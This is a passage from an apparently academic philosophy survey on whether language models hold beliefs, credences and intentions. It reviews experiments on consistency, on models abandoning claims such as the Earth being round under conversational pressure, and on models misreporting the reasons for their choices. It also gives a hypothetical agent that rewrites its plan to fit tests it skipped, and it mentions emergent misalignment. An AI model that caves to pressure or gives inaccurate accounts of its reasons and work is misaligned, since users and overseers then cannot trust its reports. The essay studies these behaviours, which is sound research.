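But Brandom's theory also requires commitment. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment that other people can challenge, and she then has to defend the claim or withdraw it. A chatbot will produce reasons on request and withdraw a claim under pressure. A defender of models can say that this amounts to taking part in the practice of making and defending claims. A sceptic can say that, whether or not the chatbot intends to communicate anything, it only produces the text that a committed speaker would produce. More records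 of the same behaviour won't settle this, because being committed to a claim means that one *should* defend or withdraw it when challenged, and a committed speaker can fail to do either.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Philosophers often express the standard for belief in the slogan that belief aims at truth. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain it by comparing belief with imagination. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, and nothing is wrong with that. If you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. A state can therefore represent the world without being a belief.

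They use this to argue that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs. Its inner states serve to give the next token a probability that matches the training text. If that text often repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a base model that makes the myth a likely continuation is working properly. Even if the model contains a detailed representation of the world, a simpler but false one might predict the text just as well, and by the standard of pre-training nothing would be wrong with it.

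Post-training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects inner states partly because they help produce true answers, so a state that leads to the myth is defective. Hofweber and colleagues think that such states can become beliefs. They suggest this could also happen if a model received images from a camera that connects it to its surroundings, or if developers chose the training text *because* it is true. Text that happened to be true would not be enough, because a standard depends on what the states are supposed to do, not on how accurate they turn out to be.

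Human raters can reward only what they think is true, and Friedl and colleagues use this weakness in their example about code. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare it with an old puzzle about people, whose senses show them only how things appear. Automatic checks of mathematical answers link training to truth more directly than ratings do. But post-training also rewards answers for being helpful, concise or pleasant. Training may therefore have given a model's states about arithmetic the function of being true, but given the states behind its praise for a poem the function of pleasing the poet.

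Having a standard of truth is also not enough for belief. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is defective, but nobody thinks it believes anything. Hofweber and colleagues' argument depends on models having inner states that represent the world, which they assume without defending.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

If a system's states aim at truth, they ought to be consistent, since truths never contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a rule that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such rule applies to it. They classify base models as arational, since the text of the internet is full of contradictions and a model that learned it well would reproduce them. They hold that the rule does apply to models trained for truthfulness,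 as it does to people.

They extend this to degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. To measure a model's credence in a statement, they propose asking whether it is the case and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Replies such as "yes" and "sure" count as assent. If assenting replies have a total probability of 0.60, dissenting replies have 0.15, and the rest are refusals to answer, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8.

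Suppose the same method gives a credence of 0.4 in the statement's negation. The two credences add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws of probability. A standard argument that this is a fault uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better.

| Credences in the statement and its negation | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
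|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in this way. Any system that aims at truth, human or model, therefore has a reason to be coherent. But if a system aims only to match its training text, the Brier score doesn't measure how well it achieves that aim.

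Hofweber and colleagues don't think rules for revising beliefs over time apply to models yet, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This is less clearly a problem for agents that can look things up. They also warn that their measure of credence covers only what a model reveals in its replies, so it would fail for a model that lies. A probe would not have that limitation, if it worked.

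A model that contradicts itself is also hard to judge, because it may be breaking the rule of coherence or reproducing contradictions in its training text. To separate the two, researchers would need to control how contradictory that text was. In a companion experiment with partly artificial text, the same group found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was. When the researchers updated the model with new information, it fell far short of what the laws of probability require.

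### From a requirement to a verdict on models

Hernandez Flowerman draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same starting point. She considers views on which belief has a standard merely as part of what the word means, and views on which believers really ought to meet that standard. She argues that if either kind of view is right, the structure of language models makes them incapable of belief. Hofweber and colleagues also think belief has a standard, but they think the right training can make a model subject to it, while she thinks a model's structure rules that out.

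Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has a standard of its own. In his view, people ought to believe some things, but only for moral, personal or other reasons of the kinds that apply to conduct in general. If Papineau is right, the lack of such a standard could not prevent a model from having beliefs, because human beliefs don't have one either.

Sceptics who require inner states also have to show that models lack them, which is harder than showing that researchers haven't found them. A probe can fail because the model has no state that tracks truth, because the state has a form that a linear probe can't read, or because the model tracks truth differently for each subject. A successful probe is more informative than a failed one, particularly if altering the state it found changes what the model does.

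A base model is the best candidate for a system with many dispositions and no beliefs, since it answers questions about capitals but is trained only to match text. A representationalist who doesn't think belief requires a standard might still find that it has beliefs. Post-training may leave its dispositions to answer such questions much the same, but it gives the network's states another function, and on Hofweber and colleagues' view some of those states may have become beliefs.

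## Whether models' answers are consistent enough to count as beliefs, and whose beliefs they would be

Dispositionalists, interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what a belief is, but none of them would say that a chatbot believes the museum closes at four if its answers about the closing time varied at random. They don't require perfect consistency, since people contradict themselves too. David Lewis, for example, held three incompatible beliefs about the streets of Princeton. Researchers can measure how consistent a model's answers are, but they first have to decide which answers should agree, because two conversations with the same model can each be consistent and still contradict each other.

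### Token probabilities and credences

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* why it takes an argument to treat these probabilities as the model's credences, or degrees of confidence. A credence attaches to a proposition rather than to a token, for example the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

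Researchers therefore need a rule for getting from one to the other. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed the film, and the next token has these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "Absolutely" and other ways of agreeing | 0.10 |
| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.20 |
| Anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.10 |

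The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.50 but leaves out "Sure". Adding up all the ways of agreeing gives 0.60, but the same rule gives a credence of only 0.10 that Fincher did *not* direct the film, and the two credences should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues' rule, which counts only agreement and disagreement, gives 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. Keeling and Street object that such a rule leaves out "Probably", which expresses an opinion about Fincher just as "Yes" does. To include it, a rule would have to combine the probability of the word with the confidence the word expresses, and they see no obvious way to do that. The probabilities can also change when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the meaning is the same.

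Researchers also ask models to state their confidence, or ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. Any single statement of confidence depends partly on chance, and the temperature and other sampling settings can distort the counts. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and not excluding unlikely tokens from sampling. This addresses the distortion, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. They conclude that models may plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

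These objections are strongest against taking one number from one prompt as the model's credence. A researcher could instead treat each answer as imperfect evidence of a credence and check whether many different answers point to the same credence.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

One case in Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 work is a 70-year-old man who reports neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. It is unknown whether he has chronic kidney disease. If a model has a credence about this, the same credence should show when it estimates his risk, decides whether to screen him or considers a bet on the result.

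They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The patients came from a US health survey. A second set came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The third set described social science experiments, and the unknown was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result. For every case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to each of nine models:

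- Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve asked for a decision on stated terms. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four described a bet, and four compared the costs of the two possible mistakes.

The twelve questions form matching sets. For example, one bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, the average score is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. A model that cares only about average points should therefore accept this bet in exactly the cases where it would screen with a threshold of 1/3. It should make the same choice when a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test. The other sets correspond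 to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that all 16 answers depend on one hidden number, z, which lies between 0 and 1 and varies from case to case. They used four-fifths of the cases to estimate how a model's answer to each question depends on z. For the rest, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they reversed the test and predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions.

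For decisions with a threshold, stated or implied, one of their formulas is

logit(P) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

where P is the probability that the model acts, τ is the threshold, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). The numbers α and β come from the data. If α is 0, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is exactly at the threshold, and a larger β makes its decisions change more sharply there.

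For example, suppose α is 0, β is 3 and z is 0.6, so logit(z) is about 0.405. A threshold of 1/2 has a logit of 0, so the right-hand side is 3 × 0.405, or about 1.22, and P is about 0.77. A threshold of 1/3 has a logit of about −0.693, so the right-hand side rises to 3 × 1.099, or about 3.30, and P is about 0.96.

| Threshold in the instructions | Probability of acting if z = 0.3 | Probability of acting if z = 0.6 |
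|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 1/5 | 0.83 | 0.995 |

A model that applied its thresholds perfectly would have only 0s and 1s in this table.

For capable models, the predictions ranked about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a measure called concordance), where guessing would get 50%. They also accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number for each case made no detectable difference, and neither did allowing more complicated curves.

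With the best models, Smolin and Wilder could have asked far fewer questions, because inferring z from the single stated probability kept over 90% of the predictive success they got from all the other answers together. For these models and questions, chance variation in a stated probability does little to weaken the predictions. The formula also predicted the best models' decisions in a domain or a style of question that they had left out when estimating α and β.

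Weaker models were more sensitive to how a question was framed. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, because a dislike of risk could explain it. If so, the model's credence might be the same in both cases, and the difference might come from something more like a desire.

### What makes the hidden number a belief

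A propensity score such as risk aversion is also a hidden number that predicts a model's answers, but it describes the model in general and stays the same from one question to the next. The number z is about a particular patient's kidneys, so it varies from patient to patient. It must also affect every kind of answer in the direction a belief would. For example, in Smolin and Wilder's analysis, a higher z can never make a model less likely to recommend screening.

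In a separate blog post, Wilder explains why they need such restrictions. A system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and bizarre enough beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. Wilder therefore thinks some standard for how a rational agent would act on its beliefs is unavoidable. One such standard is that a belief should sum up everything the agent knows about the question. If a model's decisions to screen were better guides to who was ill than z was, z would be missing something the model had used. Smolin and Wilder found that z missed very little for capable models.

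An interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who doesn't require consciousness, has good reason to call z a degree of belief. A representationalist can reply that every prompt contained the patient's details and told the model to reason before answering. The 16 answers might agree because the network carried out 16 similar calculations, with no state that lasted between them. Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. They also warn that whatever functions as belief in a model may work differently from belief in people, and that single decisions about yes-or-no facts are a small part of what people use models for.

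Consistency doesn't always improve with capability. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers stay consistent as the context gets longer. They designed multiple-choice questions where any option counts as correct, so a model could not score well just by being good at the task. Making a model larger did not by itself make it more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did improve consistency, but those models also made more logical mistakes.

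### Giving way under pressure

Smolin and Wilder asked their questions without trying to change the models' answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to change them. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that giving it up would force changes almost everywhere. They chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the last as the least central.

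They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, running the same 20-turn script five times for each model and proposition. The script contains no evidence against the proposition. Some turns appeal to friendship or partnership, which supposedly requires shared beliefs. Others argue that the model's convictions are only statistical outputs, turn its earlier concessions against it, or attack the way it argues.

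Every model gave way at some point, the October models usually within three to eight turns. Several of the later ones, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but not the philosophical arguments. They typically conceded that their confidence was just a product of training, and some turns later withdrew the claim. No model kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, as a person might when a friend "proves" that motion is impossible.

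This is evidence against the stability that Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, which should survive when a user merely insists. But the measure is strict. Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs, so a model with a 10% chance of giving way at that turn would fail about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). They also count suspending judgment as giving way, just like saying the Earth is flat. They didn't test people with the same script. Nor did they compare these propositions with less central ones, so the results don't show whether models hold core beliefs more firmly than trivial ones.

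Some of the prompts also invite the model to pretend. One asks it to take a risk "just between us", and DeepSeek's model replied that it was putting down its shield and that the Earth was flat. If a friend gave that answer to such a plea, we would suspect she was humouring us. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies explicitly framed as hypothetical, but acknowledge that they can't rule out unannounced pretence. A useful follow-up would be to ask for something practical later in the same conversation, such as the shortest flight path from Sydney to Santiago. If the model gave a route that assumed a round Earth, it would be hard to maintain that it had come to believe the Earth was flat.

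### Saying something and denying that one believes it

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence could easily be true, since people often don't believe it is raining when it is. The usual explanation of this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. A system that understood this connection between assertion and belief would understand something important about what belief is for.

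In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models Moore's sentences about 200 propositions and asked whether the speaker made sense. Eleven of the models were from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

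The oddness should disappear if Robin isn't asserting anything. In another version, a teacher has Robin read out a worksheet that says "The side gate is closed" and add a comment, and Robin reads the line and adds "but I don't believe that". The researchers compared how often the models accepted a sentence in this classroom and in an ordinary setting:

| Sentence | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
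|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models' judgments therefore depend on what Robin is doing as well as on her words. Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgments by working out what someone in Robin's position would say. They had each model rate what Robin might say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in, given what she had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but is too frightened to believe it. According to most of the models' ratings, Robin would then say that the walkway is *not* safe, and would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, many of the same models rated the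 frightened Robin as a likely speaker.

With reasoning on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out in their own earlier ratings, depending on the model family. The two sets of ratings agreed in every situation for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the models saw Moore's sentence without context, they rejected it in 70% of their chains of reasoning by naming the paradox or citing the rule that assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, which may explain the inconsistency.

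A philosophy student may also learn the rule from a textbook before learning to apply it, and she has beliefs the whole time. The experiment also concerns Robin's assertions rather than the models' own. It shows that a model can give the right verdict about a belief without reasoning from what the believer knows, which is a reason not to infer too much from a few correct verdicts.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

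People also expect a believer to be able to say, at least roughly, why she chose as she did. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with the reasons they gave. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better in every respect. The model then named the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems were about public policies and software. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

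The weight each model gave to each attribute was estimated from 400 training problems on each theme. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. In a hypothetical example, a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.0 and durability 1.5, and drug A beats drug B by two levels on efficacy and one on durability. Efficacy then contributes 2.0 and durability 1.5, so efficacy contributes more to this choice even though durability has the greater weight.

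The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the reason a model gave matched the attribute estimated to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of their answers.

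Part of the mismatch comes from near-ties, where two attributes contribute almost equally and either would be a fair answer. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two attributes, the stated reason differed from the estimated driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest gap. But near-ties don't explain all of the mismatch. In 314 cases where the stated reason and estimated driver differed, Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute from the problem and asked again. Deleting the estimated driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated reason.

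They describe the result as a weak and local form of "superficial belief". A model might have two separate beliefs here: that drug A is the better choice, and that efficacy was the reason for choosing it. The evidence for the first is fairly good, since the choices follow a stable pattern, but models are unreliable about the second. A model's mistake about its reasons doesn't show that it had no view about the drugs, but it does mean that evaluators shouldn't rely on the model's explanation to find out what its choices depend on.

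### Weights, conversations and personas

So far, this section has treated the model as the thing whose answers should agree. But a popular model takes part in many conversations at once, and its system prompt may have it play a tutor in one and a medieval sailor in another. We would not expect the two characters to give the same answers about America, which the sailor would not have heard of.

According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to when we use a language model: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread, which links the successive stages of a conversation. The hardware is an unpromising candidate because a company can process one message on one machine and the next on another without the user noticing. Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads of memory based on conversations. On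 this account, the tutor and the sailor are two quasi-agents, each with its own quasi-beliefs.

Simon Goldstein, who developed an interpretationist account of ChatGPT with Harvey Lederman, reaches a similar conclusion about real beliefs, arguing that each conversation is its own agent. He thinks much talk of personas and role play comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

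In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a view close to Chalmers's, that a virtual instance is a strong candidate for a mind. Their reason is that attention, which mixes information from different tokens, connects the instance's earlier and later stages somewhat as psychological links connect the stages of a person's life. They also find two rival views promising. One identifies the mind with a persona within a single instance, and the other with a persona that belongs to the model and can recur in many instances. On the second view, two users whose chatbots run on the same model and play the same tutor persona would be talking to the same mind.

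Training experiments give the persona views some support. Wilder notes that training a model to behave badly in one way can affect traits the training didn't target, a result known as emergent misalignment. This may happen because the model takes on a character who would behave that way. If so, a persona can organise a model's dispositions across many conversations.

### Consistent within, inconsistent between

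Dennett's test for a real pattern is one way to compare these candidates. Suppose a model discusses the same game of Werewolf in 100 separate conversations. In half of them, it concludes in its opening reasoning that Jamie is the werewolf, and in the other half that Jamie isn't. The user then asks ten yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on whether Jamie is the werewolf. Within each conversation, about 95% of the replies fit the opening conclusion.

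Listing all 1,000 replies takes 1,000 bits. Attributing one belief about Jamie to the weights saves nothing, because half the replies are exceptions. Attributing a belief to each conversation takes only about 386 bits, 100 to record the conclusions and about 286 to record which replies don't fit them, so the conversations have beliefs about Jamie but the model as a whole doesn't. Attributing a separate belief to every reply would remove the exceptions but take 1,000 bits again. The bearer of a belief can therefore be too small as well as too large, and dividing contradictory replies into smaller groups doesn't always produce groups that have beliefs.

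Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment along these lines with two of the models they studied, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning. They then sampled five independent answers about the probability from the end of each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the passages of reasoning.

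They also asked the model all 16 questions after each of 20 passages per case. A z inferred from some of the answers generally predicted the others better when both sets followed the same passage, but its predictions were usually better than guessing even when the passages differed. Conversations with the same weights therefore have a good deal in common. It makes sense to attribute a view to the model when nearly all of its conversations share it, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and to attribute a view about Jamie only to the conversation that arrived at it.

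Attributing beliefs to individual conversations rather than to the weights doesn't remove every inconsistency. The models that stopped saying the Earth is round changed their answers within one conversation. Someone who attributes beliefs to personas could say that the user's pleas for trust brought out a different character. But if every change of answer counts as a change of character, no persona can ever be inconsistent. A change of character would need separate evidence, for example that the model's tone and its answers on unrelated subjects changed at the same turn. The conflicting ratings of Robin did come from separate prompts, so on Goldstein's view different agents gave them. This only partly resolves the conflict, because the weights were the same, and whichever agent answered one question would probably have given the conflicting answer to the other.

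### Role play and the player

In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict its output, as we do with characters in a play, without supposing that anything literally believes or wants. The proposal is especially helpful with outputs that can't be true. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine business. The model generated messages promising customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body and so couldn't do this, but the promise fits the character of a shopkeeper.

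Shanahan and colleagues offered this as a useful way to think and were careful not to claim that models have no mental states. Shevlin considers a stronger version that does make that claim, and raises an objection that Shanahan's group had also recognised. An actor playing a furious king shouts because the actor knows the part and intends to play it, even though the king isn't real. Likewise, if a model plays the part of a helpful assistant, it seems that something must be playing it, and that this player needs beliefs and intentions of its own.

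One reply is that the training text explains why models' answers are consistent. Shevlin compares this with a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can be striking and intelligible although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits base models, which shift between voices, but not current assistants, which maintain one character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other agents.

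The objection is weaker than it looks, because a character can stay consistent without a performer behind it. Training can select a network that keeps the character consistent, much as natural selection shaped the honeybee's dance. But this reply doesn't show that there are no beliefs at all. If the character changes its plans when it learns that a venue has closed, and draws the right conclusions for the guest list, it has the dispositions that narrow dispositionalists identify with belief. The character itself may be the believer, with no performer behind it, which is roughly Goldstein's position.

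According to Wilder, if a model is a platform that can simulate many agents, then a simulated tutor and a simulated sailor who disagree are two agents with different beliefs. But if there is one agent beneath the personas, some of their disagreements might show that its beliefs are incoherent, or that it has none.

Beliefs that belong to a conversation are short-lived. The belief that Jamie is the werewolf lasts only as long as the text that supports it, unless the software saves that text and supplies it again. Shevlin doesn't think this disqualifies such states, since human beliefs vary too. People hold political convictions for decades but forget within an hour where they put their glasses. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet often fail to fit this into the rest of what they think. Some philosophers class the delusion as partly belief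 and partly imagination. Shevlin suggests judging a model's states in the same way, by how far they respond to evidence, lead to further conclusions and carry emotional weight. The view that Jamie is the werewolf could respond to evidence and lead to further conclusions without carrying any emotional weight.

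## Whether goal-directed tendencies amount to intentions

Even if one of those conversations about Werewolf does contain a stable belief that Jamie is the werewolf, the model may not intend to get Jamie voted out. A player with the same belief might want the werewolf to win, or might not care who wins. Even wanting Jamie out would fall short of intending it, just as Marta could want to take her umbrella and still be weighing that against keeping her hands free. A model could therefore pass every test of belief and intend nothing. Intention without belief is less likely, because someone who intends to do something normally has some belief about how to do it.

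### Actions that answer to "why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. She imagines a man pumping drinking water that he knows is poisoned into a house's tank. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to kill the people inside. He acts intentionally under each of these descriptions. The pump may also be clicking out a rhythm, but if he is asked why he is making it and replies that he hadn't noticed, the question doesn't apply and he isn't making the rhythm intentionally. If he instead replies "for no particular reason," the question still applies, because he has accepted it.

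Language models readily give reasons when a user asks for them, so a stated reason alone is weak evidence of intention. Freedman and Toni found that a model's stated reason often differed from the attribute that seemed to drive its choice. If Anscombe's test is treated as a pattern of dispositions, it has to include more than what a system says. A system that acts for a reason should also tend to stop, or do something else, when the reason no longer holds. For example, the man at the pump would stop if he learned that the house was empty.

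Another of Anscombe's examples suggests a further disposition. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Many agents write a plan to a file before they start work. Suppose the plan includes running the tests before releasing some code, and the agent releases it without running them. If the agent then goes back and runs the tests, the file works like the shopper's list. If it edits the plan to fit what it did, the file is more like the detective's.

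### Settling what to do

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman gives an account of intentions for the future. People have too little time to reweigh all their options at every moment, so they settle some matters in advance and plan around them. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it and tends not to reconsider. They then work out how to do it and rule out options that conflict with it.

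An agent arranging a colleague's trip to Lyon can choose between trains at 9.10 and 9.40, and nothing favours either. The agent's beliefs and desires don't determine which train to choose, so something else has to. If the agent settles on the 9.10, Bratman's account implies a pattern that a mere wish for a morning train would not produce.

| What happens next | If the agent intends to use the 9.10 | If it only wants a morning train |
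|---|---|---|
| A message mentions the 9.40 but adds nothing new | It keeps to the 9.10 | It may switch |
| Someone proposes a meeting that ends at 9.20 | It declines or moves the meeting | It accepts, since the 9.40 is still possible |
| The colleague needs a taxi to the station | It books one in time for the 9.10 | It has no fixed time to book for |
| The railway cancels the 9.10 | It reconsiders | It takes the 9.40 |

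Anyone could run this test on an existing agent. If the agent passed, the pattern would probably depend on the itinerary in its context, and deleting that text would remove the intention. The intention would then belong to the conversation or the wider system rather than to the model's weights.

Bratman also separates what people intend from what they merely expect. One pilot bombs a school to terrorise the enemy. Another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Both foresee the same deaths, but they are disposed to act differently. If the enemy were about to evacuate the children, the first pilot would have to prevent it or change his plan, while the second could carry on as before.

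### The desire to play a game

Frankish readily attributes beliefs to chatbots. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 several questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding, its replies were all consistent with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. He thinks attributing millions of similar beliefs to the model would be just as useful for predicting its outputs.

Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to chatbots than beliefs. Taking the intentional stance means attributing the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People need cooperation to meet their needs, so they want to inform, warn and persuade one another. A chatbot doesn't sustain or reproduce itself and has no social life, so Frankish sees nothing it could gain by informing anybody. But beliefs without desires don't explain why it produces any text.

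His solution comes from chess computers. An opponent has to treat a chess computer as choosing good moves for a reason in order to predict it. The computer doesn't play for pleasure or to pass the time, so the least we can attribute to it is a desire to play chess. Frankish likewise credits a chatbot with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply in ways that would count as cooperative in human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction. On this account, ChatGPT produced "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play and believed this was a good move, and it was not telling Frankish anything. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means relating to desire.

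A chess computer doesn't need chess, however. Frankish credits it with wanting to play because its design makes its moves predictable on that assumption, so the lack of a need can't by itself rule out a desire. One basic desire can also support many intentions. A computer that wants only to play chess can still intend to capture a bishop, and Frankish allows chatbots further desires that serve the game. If he is right, a chatbot may intend to produce a relevant reply but never intends to make a user believe something, so it can't lie, at least in the usual sense of trying to deceive.

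### Agents that act outside the conversation

Frankish asks why we shouldn't say that people, too, are only playing the chat game. He answers that people's speech is connected to a vast range of other behaviour, as when someone who says she is hungry also opens the fridge, and that to make sense of it all we have to attribute many desires to them.

An agent's output is also part of a web, though a smaller one. Suppose an agent reports that it has backed up a company's files. It may also have copied them, compared their sizes, found that one copy had failed and tried again. Its commands are text, like its replies, but they put the files on another disk. By Frankish's own reasoning, we should attribute whatever desires help to predict this behavior, and a desire to have the files backed up predicts the second attempt very well.

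Frankish's claim that there is only one desire is much less plausible for agents than for the chatbots he was writing about. A defender could enlarge the game so that its moves include commands, but to predict what the agent will do in a given session, we would still have to say which outcome counts as a good move. We can predict no more from "it wants to play the task game, and in this session that means getting the files backed up" than from "it wants the files backed up". Frankish's point about needs still holds in another form, since an agent is arguably no worse off when a backup fails. But that is more relevant to whether things can go well or badly for an agent than to whether the agent was trying to copy the files.

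### From missing intentions to missing meaning

Some philosophers think chatbots lack even the intentions they would need to mean anything by their words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) begins with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. So her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, rather than the most sensible reading available to her listeners. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else.

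They don't require Sita to think about her intentions. An intention can be implicit, which on their account means that an inner representation with the right content explains what she says. They give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often splits it at points unrelated to meaning. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit intention would be an intention to predict tokens. The network also receives the same list of numbers for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket.

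The last reason holds only for the network's first step, before attention adds information from the surrounding text about caves or cricket. The argument from training resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Whether inner states with the right content explain a model's output is an empirical question. Experiments in which researchers alter such a state and the text changes are evidence that they do.

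Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion, even if correct, is only about communicative intentions. A dog can try to get a door open even though it can't intend to assert that the door is shut. Similarly, an agent might be trying to repair a program even if its reports had no literal meaning.

### From answers to intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue in the opposite direction. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They reason that answering a question is a speech act, and speech acts are actions. Anything that acts has intentions that shape what it does, and anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They claim that each of these steps is reasonable unless there is strong evidence against it, not that it holds by definition. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive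 agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept every link between answering questions and having intentions, but argue in the opposite direction that models have no intentions and so do not really answer questions. Which argument is better depends on whether we should be more confident that ChatGPT answers questions or that it lacks intentions. Cappelen and Dever reply that we use their method to learn about other people's minds, by watching and listening, without a theory of mind or a brain scan.

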